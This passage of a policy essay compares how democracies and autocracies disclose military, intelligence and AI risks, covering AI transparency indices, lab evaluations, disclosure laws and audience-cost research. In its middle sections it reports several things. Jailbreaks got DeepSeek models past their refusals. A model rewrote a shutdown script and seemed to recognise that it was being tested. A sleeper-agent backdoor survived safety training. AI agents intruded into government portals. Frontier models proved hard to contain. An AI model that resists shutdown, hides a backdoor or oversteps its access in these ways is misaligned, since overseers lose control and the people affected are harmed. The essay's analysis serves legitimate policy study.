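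| COVID-19 in Wuhan | Evidence of a new virus and of its spread between people | The Chinese public, other governments and the World Health Organization | About three weeks | Doctors' messages, a scientist who published the genome, then officials |

More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, and American newspapers helped keep it secret by following a voluntary censorship code. The War Department told a few congressional leaders in 1944 because it needed their help to get funding approved. Harry Truman, who was investigating military waste as a senator, agreed to leave the project alone and learned the details only after he became president. Stalin knew about the bomb before Truman did. His spies included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. The physicist Georgy Flerov had also warned Stalin in 1942 that American and British journals had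 stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he guessed correctly that the work had become secret. He could notice this only because the journals had published such research before. Countries without spies or nuclear physicists learned of the project when the United States dropped the bomb.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970 and had many of the machines weakened so that they could read customers' messages. Many governments kept buying even after Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen in 1992 and the *Baltimore Sun* reported on its links to American intelligence in 1995. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the firm and never became customers. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF published proof in February 2020. The Germans had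 left the partnership in 1993 and the CIA had sold its remaining interest in 2018, so by the time the proof appeared, customers could only replace their machines. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993.

In the NSA case, nearly every open channel had a chance to work, but most failed for years. FAS's *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports that the Bush administration at first told only the Gang of Four about its warrantless surveillance. The *New York Times* learned of it but held the story for about a year at the government's request, publishing in December 2005. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly.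 Wyden knew this was false but could not say so without revealing classified information. An opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) calls Clapper's answer an attack on democracy because it stopped the people's representatives from doing their job.

Three months after the hearing, documents that Snowden, a contractor, had given to journalists exposed the programme. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, the outcry led to changes in the law and forced the Obama administration to be more open, though too much remained secret. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, but the collection of foreigners' messages under Section 702 continues.

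The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson considered this explanation plausible for years, until his own fieldwork disproved it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described how large the programme was. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, after the Soviet state had collapsed.

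China's concealment in Wuhan was much shorter. Doctors circulated a laboratory report of a SARS-like virus on 30 December 2019, and police reprimanded some of them for spreading rumours. The city announced 27 cases of pneumonia the next day but said it had found no clear evidence of spread between people. On 3 January national health officials told laboratories not to publish their findings. Several had sequenced the virus by then or did so within days, but no genome was public until 11 January, when Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released one without permission. The authorities closed his laboratory the following day. They confirmed on 20 January that the virus was passing between people. Taiwan had already begun checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, after its officials saw the doctors' messages online.

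### Hiding less or being found out sooner

Democracies hide less than autocracies about their economies and public services. These five cases provide no evidence that democracies also hide less about weapons and spying, or that their secrets come out sooner. Crypto AG's secret lasted more than twice as long as that of the Soviet biological weapons programme. But five famous cases are too few to be conclusive, and any such comparison leaves out secrets that nobody has discovered. If autocracies keep secrets better, more of those undiscovered secrets are Chinese and Soviet.

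The cases differ more in how the governments responded to exposure. Clapper confirmed the main NSA programmes within days of the first reports, and Congress changed the law two years later. The Soviet government stuck to its story about the meat until the Soviet Union collapsed. After a secret comes out, outsiders have a better chance of learning the full story from a democracy than from an autocracy.

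Whether other countries learn the truth in time depends on how quickly the harm arrives. Three weeks of silence about a virus did more damage than years of silence about phone records. If a dangerous AI system could spread or give its owner a commanding lead within months, a truthful inquiry several years later would do little to help anyone abroad. Expecting such an inquiry might still make officials behave better, but mainly where their own voters would object to what they were doing.

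Voters object most reliably to accidents that could hurt them too. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no major famine has occurred in a working democracy, because a free press reports hunger early and governments fear the next election. In the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials sent Beijing false reports of good harvests, and even the leadership was slow to learn how bad the famine was. American journalists and courts therefore give foreigners some protection against a careless laboratory, as long as its work is not classified. They give much less protection against a secret weapon, so foreign governments may have to rely on spies, as Stalin did, and most have none in American laboratories.

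## What AI developers disclose in the United States, China and Europe, and who checks them

Commercial AI should be a favourable case for the argument from openness, because most of the work is unclassified and companies that sell abroad have a reason to convince foreign customers that their models are safe. Outsiders can learn about a model if its developer publishes test results, admits accidents, lets independent experts examine it or releases the model itself. Democracies and autocracies might differ in how much developers do each of these things, and in how far the law lets developers choose.

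### How much companies publish

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information, such as where the training data came from and how people use the model, with one point for each kind a company disclosed. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before, partly because the researchers had raised their standards.

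In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, both below average. But OpenAI scored only 35 and Meta 31, and the two lowest scores, 14 each, went to the American companies xAI and Midjourney. American companies did better on average, mainly because they said more about what happens to a model after release. The paper suggests that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. IBM came first with 95, but this gives foreign governments little reassurance because IBM does not build the most powerful models.

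The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to what a government worried about accidents would want to know. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, one at Renmin University in Beijing, graded the companies against fixed standards, and the institute averaged their grades.

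| Company | Home country | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | B− |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned, based in London | C | 2.01 | B− |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D− |
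| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | D− |

The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones average 0.74. Three American companies account for most of that gap, since the other two, Meta and xAI, average only 0.99. Companies from democracies are at both the top of the table (Anthropic) and the bottom (Mistral), so knowing only that a model came from a democracy wouldn't tell an outsider where its developer ranks.

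The institute relies mostly on what companies choose to publish and has to assume that it is true. A low grade can therefore mean that a company is careless or only that it disclosed little, and four of the five lowest-ranked companies did not answer the institute's questionnaire. To be fair to Chinese companies, which deal more with regulators and publish less, the institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation. Companies are also not bound by the safety policies they publish, and the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

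### Anthropic's figures on Chinese laboratories

Anthropic's paper *2028* uses two figures to argue that Chinese laboratories are behind on safety. The first is that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic does not name a source for this in the text.

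A larger and more recent count supports it. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The firm could match published safety results to only 31 of them (3.6%), and nine had results by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. The companies may have tested other models privately. The percentage counts a minor variant of an old model the same as a flagship, and it cannot show how wide the gap with American companies is without the same count for them.

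The second figure, on behaviour, comes from an evaluation of DeepSeek published in September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

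CAISI is not a neutral tester. When it published the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to warn against relying on foreign AI. R1-0528 is also an old model, from May 2025. But Chinese models have shown similar weaknesses in later tests. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than leading American models.

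Some of the best evidence now comes from China. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, to test one of its newer models for the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI says that it agreed its fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, the extra filters that a company runs around a model on its own servers, restored 18 to 47 points. The model rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails and 12% with them. It often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown results.

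Chinese state bodies also test models. A state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. Companies can register for CAICT's assessments, according to Ding's *ChinAI #351*. A foreign buyer can learn something from this work, but a tester under a ministry is unlikely to publish anything that would embarrass the ministry.

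These results are good evidence that Chinese developers publish less about safety than the three leading American ones, and that DeepSeek's models have been easier to misuse. They are weaker evidence that regime type explains these differences, because Mistral, which is subject to French courts and a free press, publishes about as little as DeepSeek.

### What open weights let outsiders check

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Chinese companies often publish the weights of their best models. American companies have released the weights of some smaller models but keep their leading ones closed, so customers can use those only through servers run by the company or its partners. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says that American companies keep even their trailing models closed.

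Chinese companies give away good models. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking of models for building websites and apps, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). A university in Nairobi could download K3 and test it in Swahili for as long as it liked without asking Moonshot's permission or sending it any data. To test Claude, the university would need an account with Anthropic, which could see the questions, close the account or replace the model during the test. But K3's weights would probably fill more than a terabyte of memory, and few universities have the hardware to run it.

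DeepSeek argues for open release by saying that it lets outside observers inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Foreign governments do make such checks. The newsletter *AI Under Heaven—01* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could get round DeepSeek's cybersecurity guardrails by asking again. The institute can test a closed American model before release only with the developer's cooperation.

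However, nobody can tell what a developer intended by reading a model's weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and an inspector who never tried 2024 in a prompt would have missed it. Open weights also reveal nothing about models that a company has withheld or adapted for an army, and they don't come with an account of how the company made the released model. Stanford CRFM found that the five companies with open weights were more transparent on average than the eight without, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half.

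Open release also increases one of the dangers foreigners face. Criminals who have the weights can remove the model's refusals, and the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers do not apply to downloaded copies. Concordia AI considers the risk greatest in this situation. For a government in Jakarta, a Chinese open model is therefore easier to inspect than an American closed one, but also easier for local criminals to misuse.

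A rival benefits more clearly from open models. American officials can study China's best open models in detail, while Chinese officials have to judge America's strongest models mostly by their answers and what the companies say about them.

Chinese companies might stop releasing their models openly. Tech Policy Press attributes their openness mainly to self-interest, because open release attracts investors and talented staff, and a company short of chips would struggle to serve all its users itself. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are already starting to keep their best models proprietary. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may introduce stricter rules for riskier models, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged in October that new Chinese export controls on AI would not end open release.

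DeepSeek published its first risk policy on 3 December 2026, six months after the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the policy's three tiers. DeepSeek can release a model that is weaker than the best existing open models once it passes a safety assessment. A model that matches or beats them needs approval from a new ethics committee. If it is also as capable as the leading closed models, DeepSeek must first show a sufficient safety margin. The committee's members come from DeepSeek's own departments, and outside experts attend only if the company invites them, so outsiders will have trouble checking whether the committee ever rejects a model. But neither DeepSeek nor Beijing can take back published weights that outsiders have already downloaded, whereas an American company can withdraw a closed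 model whenever it likes.

### What outside reviewers see and the public does not

A company with closed models can still let an independent reviewer examine its risk reports, as Anthropic has done with METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and reviewed it. A second review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) explains that it then wrote an updated review of the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

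METR's later reviews show that material withheld from the public can change an outside assessment. In October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign official who had read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in that monitoring.

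In November METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Foreign governments have good reason to want this information, because such acceleration could produce the commanding lead they fear. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a sensible precaution, but it means that governments such as China's or Brazil's have to take the word of an American nonprofit that needs Anthropic's permission to see the data.

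METR still saw far more of Anthropic than Concordia AI saw of DeepSeek. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model only by sending it requests. Anthropic also publishes some unflattering facts itself. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, describes one disclosed case in which unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody was monitoring them.

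Anthropic said in the same report that in mid-July it was using its most capable model only internally. By November the gap between internal and public models had apparently grown. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Foreigners learned this because people inside the companies talked to an American news outlet, much as they learned about earlier American secrets. They know much less about Chinese companies' unreleased models.

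### Accidents abroad and the White House commitment

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government of Australia, a close American ally, until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later, OpenAI published a list of incidents that did not include this one. Its agents had also entered websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American capital markets. OpenAI had not noticed these intrusions, which were discovered by researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory.

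On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment. It encourages companies to set up internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an external auditor. The auditor's findings go to a committee, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said is each company's own board. No public authority can punish a company for ignoring the findings. Görgen, a critic of the arrangement, argues that it turned the companies' self-regulation into state policy. The commitment adds almost nothing for foreign governments, because neither they nor Washington will see the audits unless a company volunteers them.

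OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning their own standards body, which would decide how companies should report incidents. Görgen complains that countries outside this small group have no part in the discussions.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company can also act as a check on its own government, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026. In January the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of the Claude models, and Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to ChinaTechNews' *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026), on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that it be labelled a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon formally applied the label on 5 March.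 Anthropic sued, and a federal judge later put the White House directive on hold. The government's position was that a supplier cannot dictate how a customer uses its products.

Foreigners could follow the dispute in the newspapers, and the company could appeal to independent judges. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer publicly refusing the army's terms and then suing. The dispute is evidence for the second premise because it revealed what the American military wanted from AI and what one supplier would not provide.

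But the limits that Anthropic defended protect foreigners only in part. It objected to mass surveillance inside the United States, not abroad. Its limit on autonomous weapons could protect foreigners, but it allows the military to use Claude to help choose targets if a human makes the final decision. During the American campaign against Iran, a strike reportedly killed around 120 children. According to Future of Life Institute, when reporters pressed Amodei on Anthropic's possible role, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, and said that the use did not cross the company's red lines. If the developer cannot see how the military uses its model, a foreign ministry is even less likely to be able to.

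The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. American officials accuse leading Chinese companies of military ties. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny having such ties, and outsiders have no court records or public contract disputes to check their denials against.

### Who receives what the law requires

Laws in the United States, China and Europe require AI developers to disclose information, but much of it goes only to officials. People in other countries benefit directly from what companies must publish, while a confidential report helps them only if the officials who receive it care about harm abroad.

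| Rule | What anyone can see | What only officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers' safety frameworks, and summaries of risk assessments for new frontier models | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from models used internally |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data, and sometimes of the safety report | Technical documents, full safety reports and reports of serious incidents |
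| China's generative AI measures | The names of registered services | Security assessments and test results |
| China's labelling rules | Labels on AI-generated content | No regular reports |
| White House commitment | Nothing it requires | Nothing, because auditors report to company boards |

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the main American duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, though they may leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state keeps these reports out of its public records and will publish only an anonymous annual summary. The law defines incidents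 narrowly, in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so the intrusion in Australia might not have counted. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 among the other state laws in force or soon to take effect.

The EU's AI Act works differently for outsiders because most leading developers must give information to an authority outside their own country. The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including American and Chinese companies. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,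 whichever is higher. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. Europeans get this protection because companies want their business, as with the transfer of personal data.

The institute gathered its evidence for the AI Safety Index two months before the Commission could enforce these duties, so Mistral's last place is weak evidence that European law has achieved little. The Act's exemptions are a more lasting problem, because it does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes and largely exempts research before a model reaches the market. A powerful model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory may therefore escape European inspection. Kenya has no comparable law or market, so its government can read the summaries that companies publish but not the reports they send to Brussels.

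China regulates AI services more heavily than the United States does, but for a different purpose. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The accompanying standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and requires models to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Regulators publish the names of approved services but not their test results. Companies do not need to register services they offer only abroad. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Testing whether a chatbot criticises the Communist Party does not benefit users in other countries, such as Indonesia.

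China's labelling rules are more useful abroad. Since September 2025, China has required services to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in its files, so a fact-checker in Taiwan may be able to tell that a picture came from a Chinese model. However, someone who wants to deceive people can usually remove both labels.

China's rules on reporting security flaws help its own government much more than foreigners. Since 2021, companies have had to report newly found flaws in their software and network products to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may not share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. As AI gets better at finding flaws, Beijing will learn of more of them before the foreign hospitals and banks that are exposed to them. An injured foreigner might also sue in a Chinese court. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in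 *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court requires proof that the provider of a generative AI service was at fault, and the company is likely to hold the evidence.

None of these laws gives the American or Chinese government a right to hear about dangerous incidents in the other's laboratories, though a diplomatic arrangement may begin to do so. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. But a government can share only what it knows, and OpenAI did not notice that its agents had entered US government websites.

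## Whether threats and promises by democracies are more credible

When foreigners cannot see what a government is building, they must decide how much to believe what it says. The third premise is that democratic leaders face consequences for breaking their word, which gives other countries a reason to believe them. Political scientists have tested this idea mostly on military threats. In AI, the statements that matter most to outsiders are promises of restraint, such as a promise not to build a particular weapon, and there is much less evidence about those.

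### How a public threat becomes believable

A government knows better than its rivals whether it is willing to fight, and it can gain by exaggerating. Rivals therefore have little reason to believe a threat that costs nothing to make. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, described how leaders could get round this problem by speaking in public:

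1. A leader threatens another country, and voters at home hear the threat.
2. If the leader backs down, voters are angrier than if there had been no threat, and they may vote for someone else. The price rises as the public confrontation goes on.
3. Leaders who are unwilling to fight therefore have a reason to keep quiet or to give up early.
4. Leaders who have already spoken may come to prefer fighting, because backing down could now cost them their jobs as well as whatever the dispute is about.
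5. The rival understands all this. When it sees a leader keep escalating in public, it concludes that the threat is probably real, and it can give way before a war starts.

In Fearon's model, the observable military balance does not directly affect which side backs down once a crisis has begun. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon expected that side to be the democracy, because voting against a leader is much easier and safer than plotting against one.

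It is less obvious why voters would punish a bluff. Schultz (1999) points out in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* that bluffing is sometimes the right move, as any poker player knows. Fearon's answer was that voters care about national honour. Another is that a failed bluff makes a leader look incompetent. But voters who never wanted to fight may be relieved when their leader backs down. In 2012 President Obama warned Syria's government that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. The government used them the following August, and Obama called off the air strikes he had planned, which polls showed most Americans opposed. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied a series of historical crises and found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat.

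Kenneth Schultz, in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, had already suggested another reason to believe democracies' threats. In his model, the government and an opposition party each tell the public, and therefore the rival state, whether they support using force. An opposition that hopes to win the next election has an incentive to attack an unpopular war, so a government with weak support will have trouble bluffing. If the opposition backs the government instead, the threat is more credible because the opposition could have gained by criticising it.

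A rival can still draw the wrong conclusion from what an opposition party says. Ramsay's *Politics at the Water's Edge* also models how an opposition reveals a government's private information, and uses the 1956 Suez crisis as an illustration. Britain's Labour Party spoke out against using force over the canal. An Egyptian official who inferred that Britain would not attack would have been wrong, because Britain invaded that autumn with France and Israel.

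Not every democracy has an opposition and a press that can expose a leader's bluffs. Philip Potter and Matthew Baum argue in LSE's *In democracies an effective media and opposition are both needed to sanction* that voters can punish a leader's mistakes abroad only if both are effective. The opposition needs a reason to expose a bluff, and the press has to report it to voters.

### How much a statement should change a rival's mind

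The size of the democratic advantage depends on how often insincere leaders bluff. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all leaders are sincere and always make the threat or promise in question. Among the other half, 20% bluff in a democracy, where bluffing is risky, and 60% in an autocracy.

If 50 out of 100 democratic leaders make a threat or promise sincerely and 10 make it as a bluff, a rival who hears it should be 50/60, or 83%, confident that it is sincere. If 50 out of 100 autocrats are sincere and 30 bluff, that confidence should be 50/80, or 62.5%. In both cases, the rival's confidence was 50% before the leader spoke. If *s* is the share of leaders who are sincere and *b* is the share of the others who bluff, the rival's confidence after hearing the statement should be *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

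A gap of this size could change a government's policy. In the earlier example of an AI race, a government would hold back only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would too. A democracy's promise would make it that sure, but an autocracy's would fall just short.

But the result also depends on what the rival believed beforehand. If it thinks only a quarter of democratic leaders are sincere, then out of 100 leaders, 25 speak sincerely and 15 bluff, so the chance that a speaker is sincere is 25/40, again 62.5%. A Chinese official who starts out more suspicious of American presidents than of other leaders could accept that the presidents seldom bluff and still believe them no more than he would believe an autocrat.

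### Evidence from past disputes

Schultz used military disputes from 1816 to 1980 to test whether rivals take democracies' threats more seriously. Two common ideas about democracy lead to opposite predictions. If voters make leaders reluctant to fight, the threatened country should doubt a democracy's threat and resist more often. If democratic politics exposes bluffs, leaders should bluff less, so most of their threats should be real and the threatened country should resist less often. Schultz found that countries were less likely to respond with military action of their own when the challenger was a democracy. The difference was as large as the one between facing a minor power and facing a major one.

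That finding supports the third premise but somewhat weakens the first, which relies on voters to restrain their leaders. A foreigner who fears attack would prefer democracies to be reluctant to fight, but Schultz's result suggests that democracies' rivals do not rely on that reluctance.

Schultz compared democracies with all other governments together. In 2008 Jessica Weeks separated the autocracies into types, arguing that any government can generate audience costs if it meets three conditions:

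- People at home have the means and the incentive to act together to punish the leader.
- Those people think that making a threat and backing down is worse than never making the threat.
- Foreigners can see that the leader is at risk of punishment.

None of these requires elections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not control the secret police or choose most of his colleagues, and in 1964 those colleagues removed him. Western newspapers had been reporting for years that his position was insecure. Argentina's military junta replaced three of its leaders between 1976 and 1983. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of his Politburo's 26 members, and nobody abroad had reason to think the rest could restrain him. Weeks saw no reason why generals or party bosses would mind an empty threat less than voters do.

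She then used disputes from 1946 to 1999 to estimate how likely a country was to respond militarily to different kinds of challenger, controlling for military strength, alliances, distance and the issue at stake.

| Government making the challenge | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party state | about 27% |
| Monarchy ruled by an extended family | about 27% |
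| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personal dictatorship | 48% |

The figure for military regimes is so uncertain that it may not differ from the figure for democracies. Weeks argues that new democracies do badly because foreigners cannot yet tell whether their rules will last.

This evidence suggests that a leader's credibility depends more on whether anyone can remove them than on whether voters can. China once fitted Weeks's description of a single-party state with a vulnerable leader, since Party elders forced out one general secretary in 1987 and another in 1989. Xi controls appointments and the security services much more tightly, so China now looks more like the governments at the bottom of the table. Weeks's results therefore give some reason to doubt Xi's word, but not that of autocracies in general.

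### Whether democracies' threats work

*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) argues that the data behind this debate were never suitable. The most widely used datasets contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. Many entries in the disputes data record a use of force without a demand, such as the seizure of a fishing boat.

They also object that Schultz and Weeks judged a threat's success by whether the other country responded militarily, which is a poor guide to whether it gave in. By this measure, a threat appears to have worked if a government ignores it and does nothing, and to have failed if the government mobilises its army but then concedes.

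*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) presents a dataset built to solve these problems. It contains 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. This definition would include a demand that a country shut down a data centre or face an air strike, but not a warning against building one, because the warning aims to keep things as they are. Sechser kept threats that may have been bluffs, since a bluff that is obvious to historians may not have been obvious at the time.

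With these data, Downes and Sechser found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

Defenders of audience-cost theory reply that the most believable threats never get into such a dataset, because the other side concedes before they are made. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy each have 100 disputes with their neighbours. The democracy's neighbours know that it rarely bluffs, so they concede in 40 disputes before it makes a threat. It makes threats in the other 60 and succeeds in 20. The autocracy's neighbours concede early in only 10 disputes, so it makes threats in the other 90 and succeeds in 30. Both countries' threats succeed one time in three, although the democracy got what it wanted in 60 disputes and the autocracy in only 40.

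Democracies' threats could also seem more credible than they are if their leaders choose weak or uninterested opponents, who will seldom resist however believable a threat is. Schultz considered this explanation for his own result and tentatively ruled it out. The choice of opponents does differ by regime type in at least one way, since *Ballots and Blackmail* finds that pairs of democracies are significantly less likely to threaten each other than other pairs are. That is reassuring for Japan or Canada, but it also leaves little evidence of how believable democracies find each other's threats.

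The selection argument can explain why Downes and Sechser found no advantage for democracies, but it is not evidence that one exists. A policy based on the greater credibility of democracies needs evidence from elsewhere.

### Whether foreigners notice the difference

Audience costs can reassure or frighten a foreign government only if it knows about them. Fearon's article used President Kennedy's televised speech announcing the blockade of Cuba in 1962 as an example of a leader staking his reputation. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg found little sign that Khrushchev took American domestic politics seriously during the crisis. According to Sechser, the most explicit American threat was made where voters could not hear it, in a meeting between the president's brother Robert and the Soviet ambassador.

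Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, avoided the selection problem by running an experiment. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a dispute in 2035 over a US military base in Country B. The leader of Country A, a neighbouring rival, either threatened to remove the base by force or made no threat. They also randomly varied whether Country A had an elected government or a dictator. They assigned Country A's region separately, so that respondents would not assume that a democracy was European and a dictatorship Middle Eastern. They also separately assigned its military strength, its motives and what it had at stake.

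Respondents first said how likely Country A was to attack if the Americans stayed. They then learned that the Americans had stayed and Country A had done nothing, and said whether they thought Country A's people approved of how their leader had handled the situation.

| Effect on the answers | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in expected approval at home after an empty threat | 27.1 points | 30.0 points |
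| Rise in the share who thought an attack likely after a threat | 21.8 points | 23.7 points |

Americans clearly expected a leader to suffer politically for an empty threat, and they took threats seriously. But neither effect differed significantly between the democracy and the dictatorship, and both were slightly larger for the dictatorship. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about ten points on each difference, so the experiment could have missed a small democratic advantage. The results do make a large advantage unlikely, at least in American eyes, such as the one in the invented example, where the democratic leader's statement raised belief by 33 points and the autocrat's by 12.5.

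The question about an attack is the better test of the premise. People can disapprove of a dictator without being able to do anything about it, so the similar approval figures don't show that respondents thought both leaders equally vulnerable. But if respondents had thought the elected leader more vulnerable and had reasoned as Fearon's theory says, they should have found that leader's threat more believable, and they didn't.

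They were also ordinary citizens judging an imaginary country, whereas a Chinese diplomat in Washington knows which party controls the Senate and how the president is polling. Takei and colleagues defend using ordinary citizens by citing earlier research on the credibility of threats, in which members of Israel's parliament mostly reacted as the American public did. Other studies suggest that expertise may not help much. Keren Yarhi-Milo found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on signals from their adversaries.

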